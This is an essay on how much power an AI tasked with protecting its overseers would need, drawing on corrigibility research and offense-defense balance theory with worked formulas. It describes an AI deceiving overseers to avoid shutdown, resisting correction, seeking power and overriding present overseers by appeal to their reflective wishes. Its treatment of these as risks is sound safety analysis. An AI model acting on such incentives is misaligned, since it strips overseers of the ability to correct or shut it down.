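# Offense-defense balance and how much power a protective AI needs

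## Why an AI that protects its overseers would want power

The offense-defense balance is how easy attack is relative to defense in a given kind of conflict. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain when states feel safe and when they go to war. A state may need a much larger army than its neighbor's to feel safe when attack is easy, but only a modest one when defense is easy. The same reasoning applies to a protective AI, meaning one whose job includes protecting the people who control it. Because somebody may attack those people, the AI has a reason to gather resources, access and influence, though it also has good reasons to gather no more than the job requires.

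One hypothetical case can illustrate the question across several kinds of conflict. An elected government has set up an oversight board, and an advanced AI works for that board. The board's members are the AI's overseers, with the right to direct it, correct it and shut it down. The board has rivals, meaning any people or AIs that could attack it or push it aside. Several of them, including a hostile state, a large company and a criminal group, run AIs of comparable ability. Rivals might steal the board's AI software, poison the board's members, ruin the government's finances or convince the public that the board is a fraud. The board has given its AI a standing instruction to keep the board safe and in charge.

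The board is an office whose members change, so "in charge" has to refer to the office rather than the people who currently hold it. If voters replace the government and the new one appoints different members, the AI has new overseers, but no attack has taken place. An AI that protected the old members from the voters would be carrying out a coup.

### Weak and strong corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. The problem behind the word, as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set it out in *Corrigibility* (2015), is that most goals give an agent a motive to resist. Suppose an agent maximizes a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The future will usually score higher if the agent goes on maximizing that same function, so it has an incentive to stop anyone from switching it off or rewriting its goals. The incentive remains even if the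 agent understands perfectly well that its programmers meant to give it different goals. A corrigible agent lacks this motive, and Soares and colleagues listed four things it must do at a minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
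4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

Even a shutdown button, a small part of corrigibility, is hard to get right. Soares and colleagues modeled an agent that acts once, sees whether the programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent receives its ordinary score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed score *c* for shutting down if somebody does. In an invented example, an honest first action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and leaves the chance of a press at 50%. A deceptive action is worth 9 but cuts that chance to 10%. The expected scores are 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c* for honesty and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c* for deception, so the agent prefers to deceive whenever *c* is below 7.75. If *c* is too large, the agent prefers to provoke its own shutdown. With another action that is worth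 9 and raises the chance of a press to 90%, this happens once *c* exceeds 10.25. Setting *c* to the best ordinary score, 10, removes both incentives in this example. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements for a shutdown button, let alone for corrigibility in general.

That model includes only the agent and its programmers, with no rival, and the four conditions likewise cover only how the AI treats the people who correct it. An AI could satisfy them while owning nothing and controlling only the machine it runs on. It would still satisfy them if it did nothing while a hostile state bombed the board's offices, because it would not have deceived anyone or resisted correction. It might need a few tools to repair a broken button, but it could message the programmers instead.

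Soares and colleagues interpret the fourth condition as a rule that a corrigible agent may create new agents only if those are corrigible too. One could stretch the condition to cover the bomb, since dead programmers can't correct anything, but a duty to protect the programmers from every outside threat is a different and much more demanding idea.

That more demanding idea comes from a 2017 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also called *Corrigibility*. He noted that people often discuss the concept in terms of narrow behaviors such as respecting an off-switch, and said he was using it in the broadest possible sense. He wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, fix his mistakes, stay informed about the AI's behavior, make better decisions, and "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them". He also wanted the systems to keep doing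 all of this. In the comments on his post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he gave an example of what a user might want from an AI: "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He added that users might be unable to tell which resources would serve their long-term goals and still want the AI to accumulate them. The AI would then rely heavily on its own judgment to decide what to gather.

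The strong version does not guarantee the weak one. Christiano meant "control" as the user would understand it on reflection. riceissa, a commenter in the same thread, replied that a person's reflective self and present self will disagree about many things, so an AI that serves the first may well leave the second unhappy. This could cause trouble with shutdown, because an AI might conclude that the board would want it left running if the board thought longer. In the running example, the board's AI has both properties. It stops when the actual board tells it to, and until then it helps the board keep control.

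Corrigibility gives an AI a reason to gather power only when it includes this added help. Board members who are dead, in prison, bribed or badly misled cannot correct an AI. If the AI's task includes keeping them able to do so, then every plausible attack on them threatens the task, and the AI needs some means of stopping it. A weakly corrigible AI might still want power for another goal, such as curing a disease, but its corrigibility would give it no reason to want power.

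Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go furthest in this direction but also add a limit. They propose AI systems whose single overriding aim is to empower a designated human "principal" to guide, correct and control them. Such a system would acquire resources only as the principal directs and only on the principal's behalf. In the running case, an AI instructed to keep the board safe would tell the board that the present defenses are too thin, say what it thinks would be enough, and wait, rather than quietly buy a data center. This limit matters a good deal for safety, but it does not settle how much power is enough, since the AI still has to recommend a figure and the board will usually be in a poor position to check it.

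*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) examines a more familiar worry, that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans, because power would be useful to them whatever their ultimate goals. Several theorems are meant to make that tendency precise, and Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how much they establish. That dispute doesn't affect the case of the board's AI, whose reason for gathering power comes from its assignment. But an outside observer would have trouble telling a loyal AI from a disloyal one, because both might spend their first year buying computers and collecting passwords.

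### What the power consists of, and why less is better

Power here means resources, access and influence that the holder can use for many purposes. For the board's AI, computing power is the most obvious kind, since it lets more copies of the AI search software for flaws or watch networks for intruders. Money can buy most other things, given time. Privileged access includes administrator rights on government networks, or the authority to halt a suspicious order at a company that synthesizes DNA. Surveillance gives early warning. Manufacturing capacity makes it possible to replace what an attack destroys and to produce masks or vaccines quickly. Weapons can stop an attacker or deter one. Influence over people determines whether officials act on a warning from the board and whether the public believes it.

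Kinds of power differ in how easily the holder can turn them to a new purpose. Money is useful against nearly any threat, while the authority to disconnect one power station has only one use. The flexible kinds are attractive to an AI that cannot foresee where an attack will come from, but their flexibility also makes them the most worrying in the wrong hands.

A mistake does more harm when a powerful AI makes it. An AI that can only read logs and write memos might misread a routine software update as the start of an attack and send the board an alarming memo. If it could cut network connections across the country, the same mistake might take hospitals offline. Power also makes the mistake harder to correct. Soares and colleagues warned that sufficiently capable systems may be very difficult to correct without their cooperation. Every data center or weapon that protects the AI against rivals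 would also protect it against the board if its corrigibility turned out to be defective. Christiano described one way corrigibility could fail. An AI that defers to its users only because it shares their long-term values can become their adversary if those values diverge slightly.

Insiders are a separate danger. A board member, or an engineer with the right credentials, might take over the AI and everything it holds, and the temptation grows as it holds more. Perfect obedience doesn't prevent this, because the AI would obey the insider who had taken control. Potham and Harms want audits, transparency logs and review boards around the principal, along with technical limits on certain harmful actions, which the principal cannot override. Making the overseer an institution helps somewhat, since an insider would have to capture more than one person, but the institution must then be well designed.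 A commenter under Christiano's post imagined an AI that enforces a treaty and answers to a judiciary, and admitted that this leaves open how to construct the judiciary.

Power also weakens outside checks, even if everybody involved means well. A legislature can restrain the board that oversees the AI because the board needs its funding, and agencies can restrain the board because it needs their cooperation. Once the AI earns its own money, runs its own sensors and makes its own equipment, the board needs neither, and the legislature and agencies lose the leverage they need to enforce the law, even if the laws haven't changed.

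Other things equal, then, less power is better, but this doesn't mean an agent should have none. Potham and Harms describe an agent that notices it is using more resources than it needs. It could drop to 80% of its current rate without losing much, or to 45% if it accepted becoming sluggish and stupid. It chooses 80% because a responsive agent is more useful to its principal, and asks the principal whether this is the right level. It cuts back partly because the principal can always use saved resources later but can never recover used ones. This argument for restraint is weaker when the resource is protection, because if this year's guards prove too few, the board may be killed before it can order more next year.

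### The argument in numbered premises

With these pieces in place, the central argument is short.

1. The AI must keep the chance of a successful attack on its overseers below some limit, for example one in a hundred per year.
2. Rivals are able to attack the overseers.
3. For rivals of a given strength, the amount of power needed to stay below the limit depends on how easy attack is relative to defense.
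4. Holding power has costs of its own, so the AI should hold no more than it needs for this purpose.
5. Therefore, once the limit and the rivals' strength are given, the offense-defense balance fixes how much power the AI has reason to gather.

Without the fourth premise, which is easy to leave out, the argument sets only a minimum on how much power the AI would want. An AI that saw no downside to power would have every reason to keep accumulating it as a precaution, even after it had enough to keep its overseers safe.

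People who want only weak corrigibility will reject the first premise, because they would rather have a passive AI that leaves protection to the police and the army. Those who accept the premise still have to agree on how much risk of a successful attack to tolerate. That limit can't usefully be zero, because no amount of power makes a successful attack impossible. The second premise is much less controversial. The open questions are how strong the rivals are and how many of them want to attack.

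Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. It assumes that we can define and at least roughly measure how easy it is to attack, which is doubtful for a conflict that mixes hacking with propaganda and disease. It also assumes that more power brings more safety, but rivals who see the board's AI arm itself may decide to strike early. Finally, it assumes that the AI can use its power well. Wei Dai doubted this for an AI that defers to human mistakes, in the thread under Christiano's 2019 post.

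On the fourth premise, few would deny that power has drawbacks, but someone who distrusts every estimate of the offense-defense balance may want a wide safety margin and accept the extra risk from insiders in exchange. The premises also allow for the possibility that, if attack is easy enough, the AI could need more power to protect the board than anyone should trust it, or the board, to hold.

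## What offense-defense balance means and how it is measured

The board's AI can't recommend an amount of power until it can estimate how easy it is to attack. Political scientists have tried to estimate this for states since the 1970s, and most of them start from a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) ranked that article among the most influential in international relations of the preceding 25 years. Jervis held that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own.

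He saw that this combines a question about spending with a question about timing. The first is whether a state needs more or less than a dollar of defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, given both sides' existing forces, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's blow. If a state needs less than a dollar, an arms race tends to die down, because each side can offset the other's latest increase with a smaller one. If striking first is better, a crisis becomes dangerous even between states that both want peace, because each has to worry that the other will strike first.

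Most later scholars kept the spending question and set the timing question aside. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that first-strike advantage is a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). In this usage, the balance concerns only how much investments in attack and defense achieve against each other.

### Two ratios and what they assume

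Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, proposed in 1995 that the offense-defense balance is the ratio of offensive to defensive investment at which the attacker wins. In his example, a state has to invest $3 million in military capabilities to defeat a state that invests $1 million and stays on the defensive, so the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann similarly divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

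Garfinkel and Dafoe find two unstated assumptions in these definitions. Lynn-Jones assumes that the ratio of attacker's to defender's spending needed for a successful attack is the same at every scale. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defense, then it must need $6 million to beat a $2 million defense, and so on up to the largest armies.

With real defenses, the ratio of what an attacker must spend to what the defender spent can change as the defender spends more. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a state that builds a wall along its border. The attacker can go through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. As an invented example, suppose the full wall costs $100 million and half a wall costs $50 million, and an attacker needs $5 million to drive through a gap but $50 million to breach the wall itself. The attacker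 can then beat half a wall with a tenth of what the defender spent, but needs half of what the defender spent to beat the full wall.

Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this problem because they tie the ratio to what the defender has deployed. Although they didn't highlight it, this makes their balance depend on the defender's spending, and a defender can sometimes improve it just by spending more.

The other assumption, which both definitions share, is that victory is all-or-nothing and the two investments determine it with certainty. That may be good enough for the conquest of a province, but it fits badly with a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure. Such an attack might black out one city for an afternoon, or three cities for a week, or do nothing, and its planners can't be sure beforehand which will happen.

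### The contest success function and two measures drawn from it

To remove both assumptions, Garfinkel and Dafoe begin with the whole relationship between investments and outcomes. Let *A* be the attacker's investment, *D* the defender's investment and *S* the attacker's success. Then

*E*[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Here *E*[*S*] is the expected success, meaning the average result if the same attack were repeated many times. The function *F* gives that average for any pair of investments. It generalizes what economists call a contest success function.

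An analyst has to choose what the variables measure. For an invasion, *S* might be the area the attacker captures, the economic value of that area, or 1 for a victory and 0 for a failure. The analyst could measure investments in money, in capabilities such as Armored Division Equivalents (a unit that adjusts the size of a force for its quality), or in utility lost, which is how much each side gives up, by its own valuation, to invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe think utility lost is often the most relevant to strategy, but it is hard to measure. Money is easier to count, but a million dollars is a trivial sacrifice for a hostile state and might be a year's income for a criminal group.

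The full function is more than anyone can usually estimate, so they draw two simpler measures from it. The ratio-for-success is

*R*(*D*) = *D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *s*}

where *s* is some chosen level of expected success. The part in braces collects every attacking investment that reaches level *s* against a defense of size *D*, and "min" picks the cheapest. The measure is therefore the defender's investment divided by the least that an attacker could spend and still expect that much success. Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender on top so that a larger number means an easier attack, which turns Lynn-Jones's ratio upside down. His 3:1 becomes one third.

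An invented case shows how much depends on *s*. Suppose the board spends $30 million a year to protect its AI software from theft, and *S* is 1 if a thief gets the software and 0 otherwise, so expected success equals the probability of theft. Suppose also that this probability is *A* / (*A* + 3*D*), a simple type of formula that economists often use for contests. It counts a defender's dollar three times as much as an attacker's.

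| Chance of theft | Least the thief must spend | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $90 million | 0.33 |
| 25% | $30 million | 1 |
| 10% | $10 million | 3 |
| 1% | about $0.9 million | 33 |

The thief has to outspend the board three to one for an even chance of success, but needs less than a thirtieth of the board's budget for a one-in-a-hundred chance. The technology is the same in every row. It is therefore right to say that defense has the advantage against a rival that wants a good chance of success, but badly misleading to say so about a rival that will gamble. The rows with low odds of success matter most to an AI that has to keep the yearly chance of a successful attack below one in a hundred.

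The companion measure, success-from-a-ratio, runs in the other direction. One fixes the ratio of investments, *r*, and reads off the attacker's expected success:

*F*<sub>*r*</sub>(*D*) = *F*(*D*/*r*, *D*)

If *r* is 3, the defender has invested three times as much as the attacker, who has invested *D*/3. In the invented case, that gives a 10% chance of theft, and equal spending gives 25%. Garfinkel and Dafoe generalized this measure from Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), which suggested measuring the balance by the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources. Van Evera's alternative measure was the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. This alternative already allows for uncertain outcomes, so at least some of the older literature took them into account.

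Both measures still depend on *D*, so both can change as budgets grow. In some of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, increasing investment by both sides favors the attacker up to a point and the defender beyond it.

### A balance belongs to a goal, a conflict and a set of actors

*F* describes one kind of attack by one kind of attacker, so neither an era nor a technology has a single balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that a balance is relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Historians who discuss how "the" balance shifted over the centuries usually mean the balance between European states that tried to take one another's territory.

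The same network can be hard to steal from but easy to disrupt. Suppose a criminal group wants to copy the board's AI software and a hostile state wants to knock the AI offline for a day. Both may break into the same network, but the thieves have to move a very large file out unnoticed, which gives the defenders time to catch them. The saboteurs need only a few minutes of access to the right switch. The balance also depends on the actors, because the state might place an agent on the board's staff and the criminals probably could not. An estimate for one pair of opponents, which scholars call a dyadic balance, may therefore be a poor guide to another pair. A systemic balance, which describes a typical pair in some group of actors, is even cruder.

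The term "offense dominant" can also mislead readers who take it literally into picturing a world in which most attacks succeed. Van Evera uses it to mean that conquest is easier than usual, and he thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending.

### The gap in the Maginot Line

The German invasion of France in 1940 helps distinguish the offense-defense balance from things that resemble it. France had built the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications, along part of its eastern border but not along its border with Belgium, and the German plan took advantage of this gap. Cost was a significant reason for the gap, according to the history Garfinkel and Dafoe rely on. They infer that the defense might have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. That is a claim about the balance because it concerns what a given amount of attacking force could achieve against a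 given amount of defending force.

The offense-defense balance doesn't depend on who moves first. The gap would have existed whichever side opened the campaign, and France had already been at war with Germany for eight months. Nuclear missiles show even more clearly that attack can be easy without giving much advantage to whoever strikes first. A country can destroy a rival's cities far more cheaply than the rival can shield them, so attack is easy. But if the rival hides missiles on submarines, the country gains little by firing first, because the submarines will fire back.

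Easy attack tends to make the first move more valuable, but one has to estimate the ease of attack and the value of moving first separately. Van Evera considers a surprise attack that reverses the ratio of forces between two states from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer, the surprise changes little, since neither state could conquer the other either way. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's forces, the surprise decides which state can conquer the other.

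Skill is harder to separate out. The German plan was good, and French commanders made mistakes. If the invasion would have failed with the two general staffs swapped and the forts, tanks and terrain unchanged, then the planners' skill mostly explains the German victory, and the campaign is weak evidence that attack was easy in 1940. Nobody can run that test, so we can learn little about the balance from the outcome of a single war.

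In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formalism, where an attacker's skill appears depends on the units of *A*, the attacker's investment. If *A* is in dollars, *F* includes the skill, because a skilled attacker gets more from each dollar, and attack looks easier. If *A* is in units of capability, the skill counts as extra investment and *F* doesn't change. Either choice is legitimate, but mixing them would count a rival's more intelligent AI twice.

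Finally, the actual balance can differ from what people believe it to be. French commanders expected the wooded hills of the Ardennes to slow an invader much more than they did. A generation earlier, European leaders commonly made the opposite mistake. They remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected attack to win, but their armies then spent years in trenches. What people believe about the balance affects whether they attack, and the actual balance then affects whether the attack works. Van Evera holds that states act on what they believe, that offense dominance is more often imagined than real, and that the perceived balance has had even larger effects on war than the actual one. A rival who wrongly thinks the board's defenses are weak could attack, so the board would need to survive foolish attacks as well as sensible ones.

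### The case against the concept

Jack Levy reviewed the idea in 1984 and found it too vague to be useful. Different writers had meant different things by it, and many had not said what they meant. The complaints accumulated from there. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, lists the standard ones:

- Nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive kinds.
- States misjudge the balance.
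- Other things matter more.
- Defense always has the advantage, so the balance explains little.
- States manipulate the balance to suit their strategies.

Scholars kept arguing after more precise definitions appeared. Van Evera counted military technology, doctrine, geography, social structure and diplomacy among the causes of the balance. Critics replied that a balance this broad is impossible to measure, and that his main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, is nearly true by definition. Critics said Glaser and Kaufmann's narrower version confuses the balance with power and skill and neglects how different factors in warfare interact. *Correspondence* (1998), by Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, contains letters from three of these critics (James Davis, Bernard Finel and Stacie Goddard) and replies from Van Evera, Glaser and Kaufmann.

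Lynn-Jones reports that other critics (James Fearon, Stephen Biddle and Keir Lieber) used the historical record to test whether the balance explains how often wars happen or who wins battles, and concluded that it doesn't. Biddle argues that how an army uses its troops matters more than the weapons of its time. At a conference in 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter said it was time to give up on the theory because it lacked empirical support. Fearon also questioned its logic, arguing that when attack is easy, a state that starts a war runs a greater risk of total defeat, which could make leaders more careful. Van Evera accepted that this deduction seems sound, but replied that very few policymakers in history have reasoned that way.

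Some standard objections to the offense-defense balance are easy to answer. The ratio-for-success requires only an estimate of how much an attacker must spend to beat a given defense, so nobody has to classify tanks, which can both attack and defend, as offensive or defensive. People can misjudge the balance, which is a reason to study their beliefs about it as well, as Van Evera does. Even if attackers always have to spend more than defenders, it matters a great deal to a small country whether they have to spend twice as much or ten times as much.

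The objection about skill and doctrine is more serious, because *F* has no definite value until someone specifies how well each side uses what it has. Garfinkel and Dafoe get a definite value in their model of an invasion by assuming that both sides distribute their forces optimally. Neither the board nor its opponents will perform optimally, so the board's AI would have to work with a range of values for *F* and could be wrong about the range.

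Lynn-Jones still found most of the standard criticisms unpersuasive in 2001, but he conceded that scholars should stop trying to agree on one definition or theory of the balance. They should accept that there are several theories and several kinds of balance, at the global and regional levels and between pairs of states. This gives up the ambition to explain war and peace with one variable, which is no great loss to the board. Much of the criticism, including the statistical tests and Fearon's point about caution, concerns predictions about when states fight. The board has a narrower need, which is to know how much it would take to stop a particular attack if one came. Levy's charge of vagueness still applies, because an AI that tells the board "offense is winning in cyber" has told it almost nothing unless it also names the attacker, the goal and the budgets.

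### Whether the balance changes at all

Maxwell Tabarrok argued in a 2023 post, *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, that the balance hardly ever changes. If he is right, nobody needs to estimate it again for each new technology. He was responding to the fear that an AI could invent technologies that let it dominate humanity. Part of his evidence was a graph of deaths in conflict over several centuries, which shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. He also expected stability because states have trouble keeping inventions secret, so an attacker will eventually have to defend itself against its own weapon and has a strong incentive to work out how.

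Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The balance is usually specific to a pair of opponents and a territory, so a worldwide death rate is at best loosely related to it. The relation could run in either direction. Easy attack should raise the death rate by making wars more frequent, but strong defenses should make wars longer, which can also raise it, as in the First World War. The death rate could therefore stay flat despite large changes in the balance.

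O'Keefe suggested territory as a better indicator, since some theorists expect the number of states in a region to fall when conquest is easy. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land. He is 99% confident that the four most powerful political units of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1%. This evidence is suggestive at most, because states also grew for reasons other than easier attack, such as learning to tax, administer and travel across large areas.

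O'Keefe has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on a long-run trend. A short period in which attack is easy can be enough to cause a permanent loss. Many societies have been conquered or wiped out, and it didn't help them that their conquerors later had to defend themselves. He also doubts that Tabarrok's reason for stability would hold between humans and an AI. An AI that didn't need breathable air could poison the atmosphere without having to protect itself from the result, so it would lack the usual incentive to find a defense.

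He also pointed out that the deadliest conflicts have become deadlier. Conflicts that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide don't appear on the graph before 1600 and occur several times a century after it. A commenter offered a different explanation, which O'Keefe called a good point. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's people, but it barely raised the global death rate because it was confined to one country. The world wars did raise it because so much of the world fought at the same time. If that is right, the rise reflects how far wars spread more than how destructive they are for those who fight them.

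A long historical average would be little help to the board, because the board has to survive every year. Its AI can still ask how little a particular rival would have to spend on a given method of attack to have a given chance of a specific kind of success against the board's current defenses. For theft of its software, the AI might get a usable range from break-in attempts and practice attacks. For a propaganda campaign, it might struggle to define the units.

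## From the balance to a required amount of power

In the invented theft case, a thief who spends $10 million has a 10% chance of copying the board's AI software if the board spends $30 million a year to protect it. By the same formula, the board would have to spend $330 million a year, eleven times as much, to cut that chance to 1% if the thief's budget stayed the same.

The same step works for any success function *F*(*A*, *D*), where *A* is the attacker's investment and *D* the defender's. Required power is the smallest investment that keeps the chance of a successful attack within a chosen limit *L*:

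*D*<sub>req</sub> = min{*D* : *F*(*A*, *D*) ≤ *L*}

This turns the ratio-for-success around, because the analyst now fixes the attack and looks for the cheapest adequate defense.

### A worked example

Let an attack's chance of success be *A* / (*A* + *kD*). The number *k* is how much a unit of defense counts against a unit of attack. The two count equally if *k* is 1, and a larger *k* means that defense is easier. Setting the chance equal to *L* and solving for *D* gives

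*D*<sub>req</sub> = (*A* / *k*) × (1 − *L*) / *L*

Suppose a rival puts 10 units of power into an attack and the board tolerates a 5% chance that it succeeds. Then (1 − *L*) / *L* is 19, and the board's AI needs 190 / *k* units.

| *k* | Required power | Share of all power in play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 95% |
| 10 | 19 | 66% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 16% |

"All power in play" means the board's power plus the rival's. In the top row the AI needs nineteen times as much power as the rival, which is close to total dominance, while in the bottom row it can be much weaker than the rival. Under this formula, doubling the rival's power doubles the power the AI needs, so the shares stay the same as the rival grows. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism and don't estimate the strength of any real rival.

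Without the *k*, the formula is what economists call the Tullock function, which Gordon Tullock developed to study people competing for government favors. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of contest models, describes it as perhaps the most studied of its kind and recommends it for problems such as cybersecurity spending, where each extra dollar buys a little less than the last.

One can also derive the formula from a race. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who search for the same flaw in an AI system, and each finds it after a random wait. The attacker's chance of finding it first is its rate of discovery divided by the sum of both rates. If the attacker would find such a flaw once a year on average and the defender nineteen times a year, the attacker wins 5% of the races. In a race,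 *k* is how many times faster a unit of defensive effort finds the flaw than a unit of attacking effort does. There is no such derivation for a bombing or a propaganda campaign, so the formula is only a convenient guess in those cases.

### Risk tolerance and the number of rivals

If the board accepts a 1% risk instead of 5%, the requirement at *k* = 1 rises from 190 to 990. At *k* = 100 it rises from 1.9 to 9.9, which is half of all power in play. For small limits the formula is close to *A* / (*kL*), so making the limit ten times stricter raises the requirement about as much as making the balance ten times worse.

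If the yearly risk stays at 5% and each year is independent of the others, the board has a 92% chance of falling to an attack at some point in fifty years. To keep the risk over the whole fifty years at 5%, it would have to hold the yearly risk to about 0.1%. That takes roughly 9,740 units at *k* = 1. Even at *k* = 100 it takes 97 units, or 91% of all power in play, so a board that wants to stay safe for that long may need most of the power even when defense has a large advantage.

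The number of rivals has a similar effect. Suppose there are ten rivals with 10 units each, and the board wants to keep the chance that any of them succeeds at 5%. If their successes are independent, each rival can have a chance of only about 0.51%. At *k* = 1 this takes about 1,945 units, provided that the same defense works in full against all ten. A single rival with 100 units would require 1,900, so dividing the same hostile power among ten rivals hardly changes the requirement. But if the AI has to split its defense into a separate part for each rival, it needs ten times as much, about 19,450 units. The requirement then grows roughly with the square of the number of rivals, because each new rival adds hostile power and also requires its own defense.

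The requirement for ten rivals is higher partly because their attempts are assumed to be independent. If all ten depend on the same flaw and succeed or fail together, defending against all of them takes only the original 190 units. But one rival that can try at full strength every month is equivalent to twelve rivals, and defending against it takes about 2,330 units.

Most defenses probably lie somewhere between working in full against every attacker and having to be split. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models the cases in between. His defender protects many surfaces, such as email and cloud accounts, with a limited capacity to process warning signs, and what it learns on one surface may help it detect an attack on another. If this capacity is split evenly and no learning carries over between surfaces, the protection on each surface shrinks toward nothing as the number of surfaces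 grows. If all of the learning carries over, the number of surfaces doesn't affect how much a unit of defense achieves relative to a unit of attack.

Bono's rule for splitting capacity can be applied to the ten rivals if we assume that each attacks by a different route. If half of what the AI learns on one route carries over to the others, it needs 1.8 times as much power as the undivided defense, or about 3,540 units. If only a tenth carries over, it needs 5.3 times as much, or about 10,200 units, which is little more than half of what full separation would require.

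Under this formula, no finite amount of power is enough for an AI whose goal is to reduce risk to zero, because each further unit of defense reduces the risk slightly but never eliminates it. An AI that the board has told to make something "as safe as possible" would have the same reason to keep gathering power indefinitely. If the board instead told it to "keep the yearly risk below 1%", it could stop once it had enough power to meet that target.

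The result is different if the rival weighs its costs. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker pays for its search in advance and profits for as long as a break-in lasts. The defender can find flaws faster or repair break-ins faster, and once the product of those two rates reaches a threshold, the attacker does best by not attacking. The threshold is the value of a break-in per unit of time, multiplied by the attacker's skill at searching and divided by the cost of the search. In their example, the threshold is 4. If both of the defender's rates are 1, the attacker invests and succeeds half the time. If the defender doubles both rates or quadruples one, the chance of a break-in falls to zero at a finite cost.

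This gives a protective AI much less reason to accumulate power without limit against a criminal group seeking a profit. It helps less against a hostile state that would spend almost anything to gain control, because the threshold rises in proportion to how much the attacker values control. Fast repair also doesn't help once a thief has copied the software. The AI will be unsure how much its rivals value success, so it can't be certain that it has deterred them. Majumdar and Chavan add that deterrence may cost a defender more than the losses it prevents, in which case the sensible choice is to accept some risk.

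### How much depends on the formula

The worked example treats power as one quantity, although computers and guards protect against different things. It assumes that the rival puts everything it has into the attack and doesn't build up its forces in response to the AI's. It also leaves out insiders, who may be a greater threat to an AI that holds more power.

Another simplification is that *k* stays the same however much the rival invests. Bono argues that an attacker will use its AI to get around whatever defenses it finds, which makes each unit of defense less effective. Suppose that *k* starts at 10 and follows one of the curves he uses, falling to 5 against a rival with 10 units and 3.3 against one with 20. To meet a 5% limit, the board then needs 38 units against the smaller rival, up from 19 with a constant *k*. Against the larger rival it needs 114 units, so doubling the rival's strength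 triples the requirement.

The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of *k*. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of formulas. In one, success depends on the ratio of the two investments, each raised to a power *m* that sets how much the size of an investment matters. The worked example used *m* = 1. With *k* at 1 and a 5% limit, the requirement of 190 units falls to 44 if *m* is 2 and rises to 3,610 if *m* is one half.

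In the other family, success depends on the difference between the investments:

*F*(*A*, *D*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*c*(*D* − *A*)</sup>)

Here *c* measures how much a given lead matters, and *e* is about 2.718. The table compares the two families for a rival with 10 units, using *c* = 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer plotted.

| Risk limit | Required power, ratio form (*m* = 1) | Required power, difference form |
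|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 84 |
| 1% | 990 | 125 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 183 |

The levels in the last column depend on the units. In any units, a tenfold stricter limit multiplies the requirement by about ten in the ratio form and adds a fixed amount in the difference form, here about 58 units. With a limit of 5% and a rival that has 1,000 units, the ratio form requires 19,000 units, while the difference form requires 1,074, or 7% more than the rival has.

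Hirshleifer thought that the ratio form suits a fight on a uniform battlefield, with full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness, while the difference form suits a fight with places to hide, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. The second description seems closer to the conflicts the board faces, but the difference form has its own drawback, since it gives a rival that invests nothing some chance of winning. Hwang noted in a working paper that changing the form can drastically alter a model's results, and that there is no consensus on which form is more plausible. An AI that gave the board a single figure for the required power would hide this uncertainty, so it should give the figure under several formulas.

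### Offensive-then-defensive scaling

All of these formulas are smooth, and none of them includes the places where an attack might land. Garfinkel and Dafoe build their models from those places and get quite different results. As both sides invest more, the attacker does better at first and then worse, which they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at a number of points along a border. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker packs as many troops as it usefully can into as few points as possible. This packing has a limit, because crowded troops block one another and are an easy target for artillery. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker needs a local advantage of, say, more than two to one.

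Suppose a border has ten points, each with room for at most one unit of an side's force. The defender spreads its force evenly, and each defending unit destroys two attacking units. If each side has 1 unit, the attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 units to the 0.1 units defending it, and gets 0.8 units through. If each side has 2 units, the attacker strikes at two points and gets 1.2 units through. With 3 units each, 1.2 units still get through, but this drops to 0.8 with 4 and to zero with 5, because the defender then has half a unit at every point, which is enough to destroy the most the attacker can send there.

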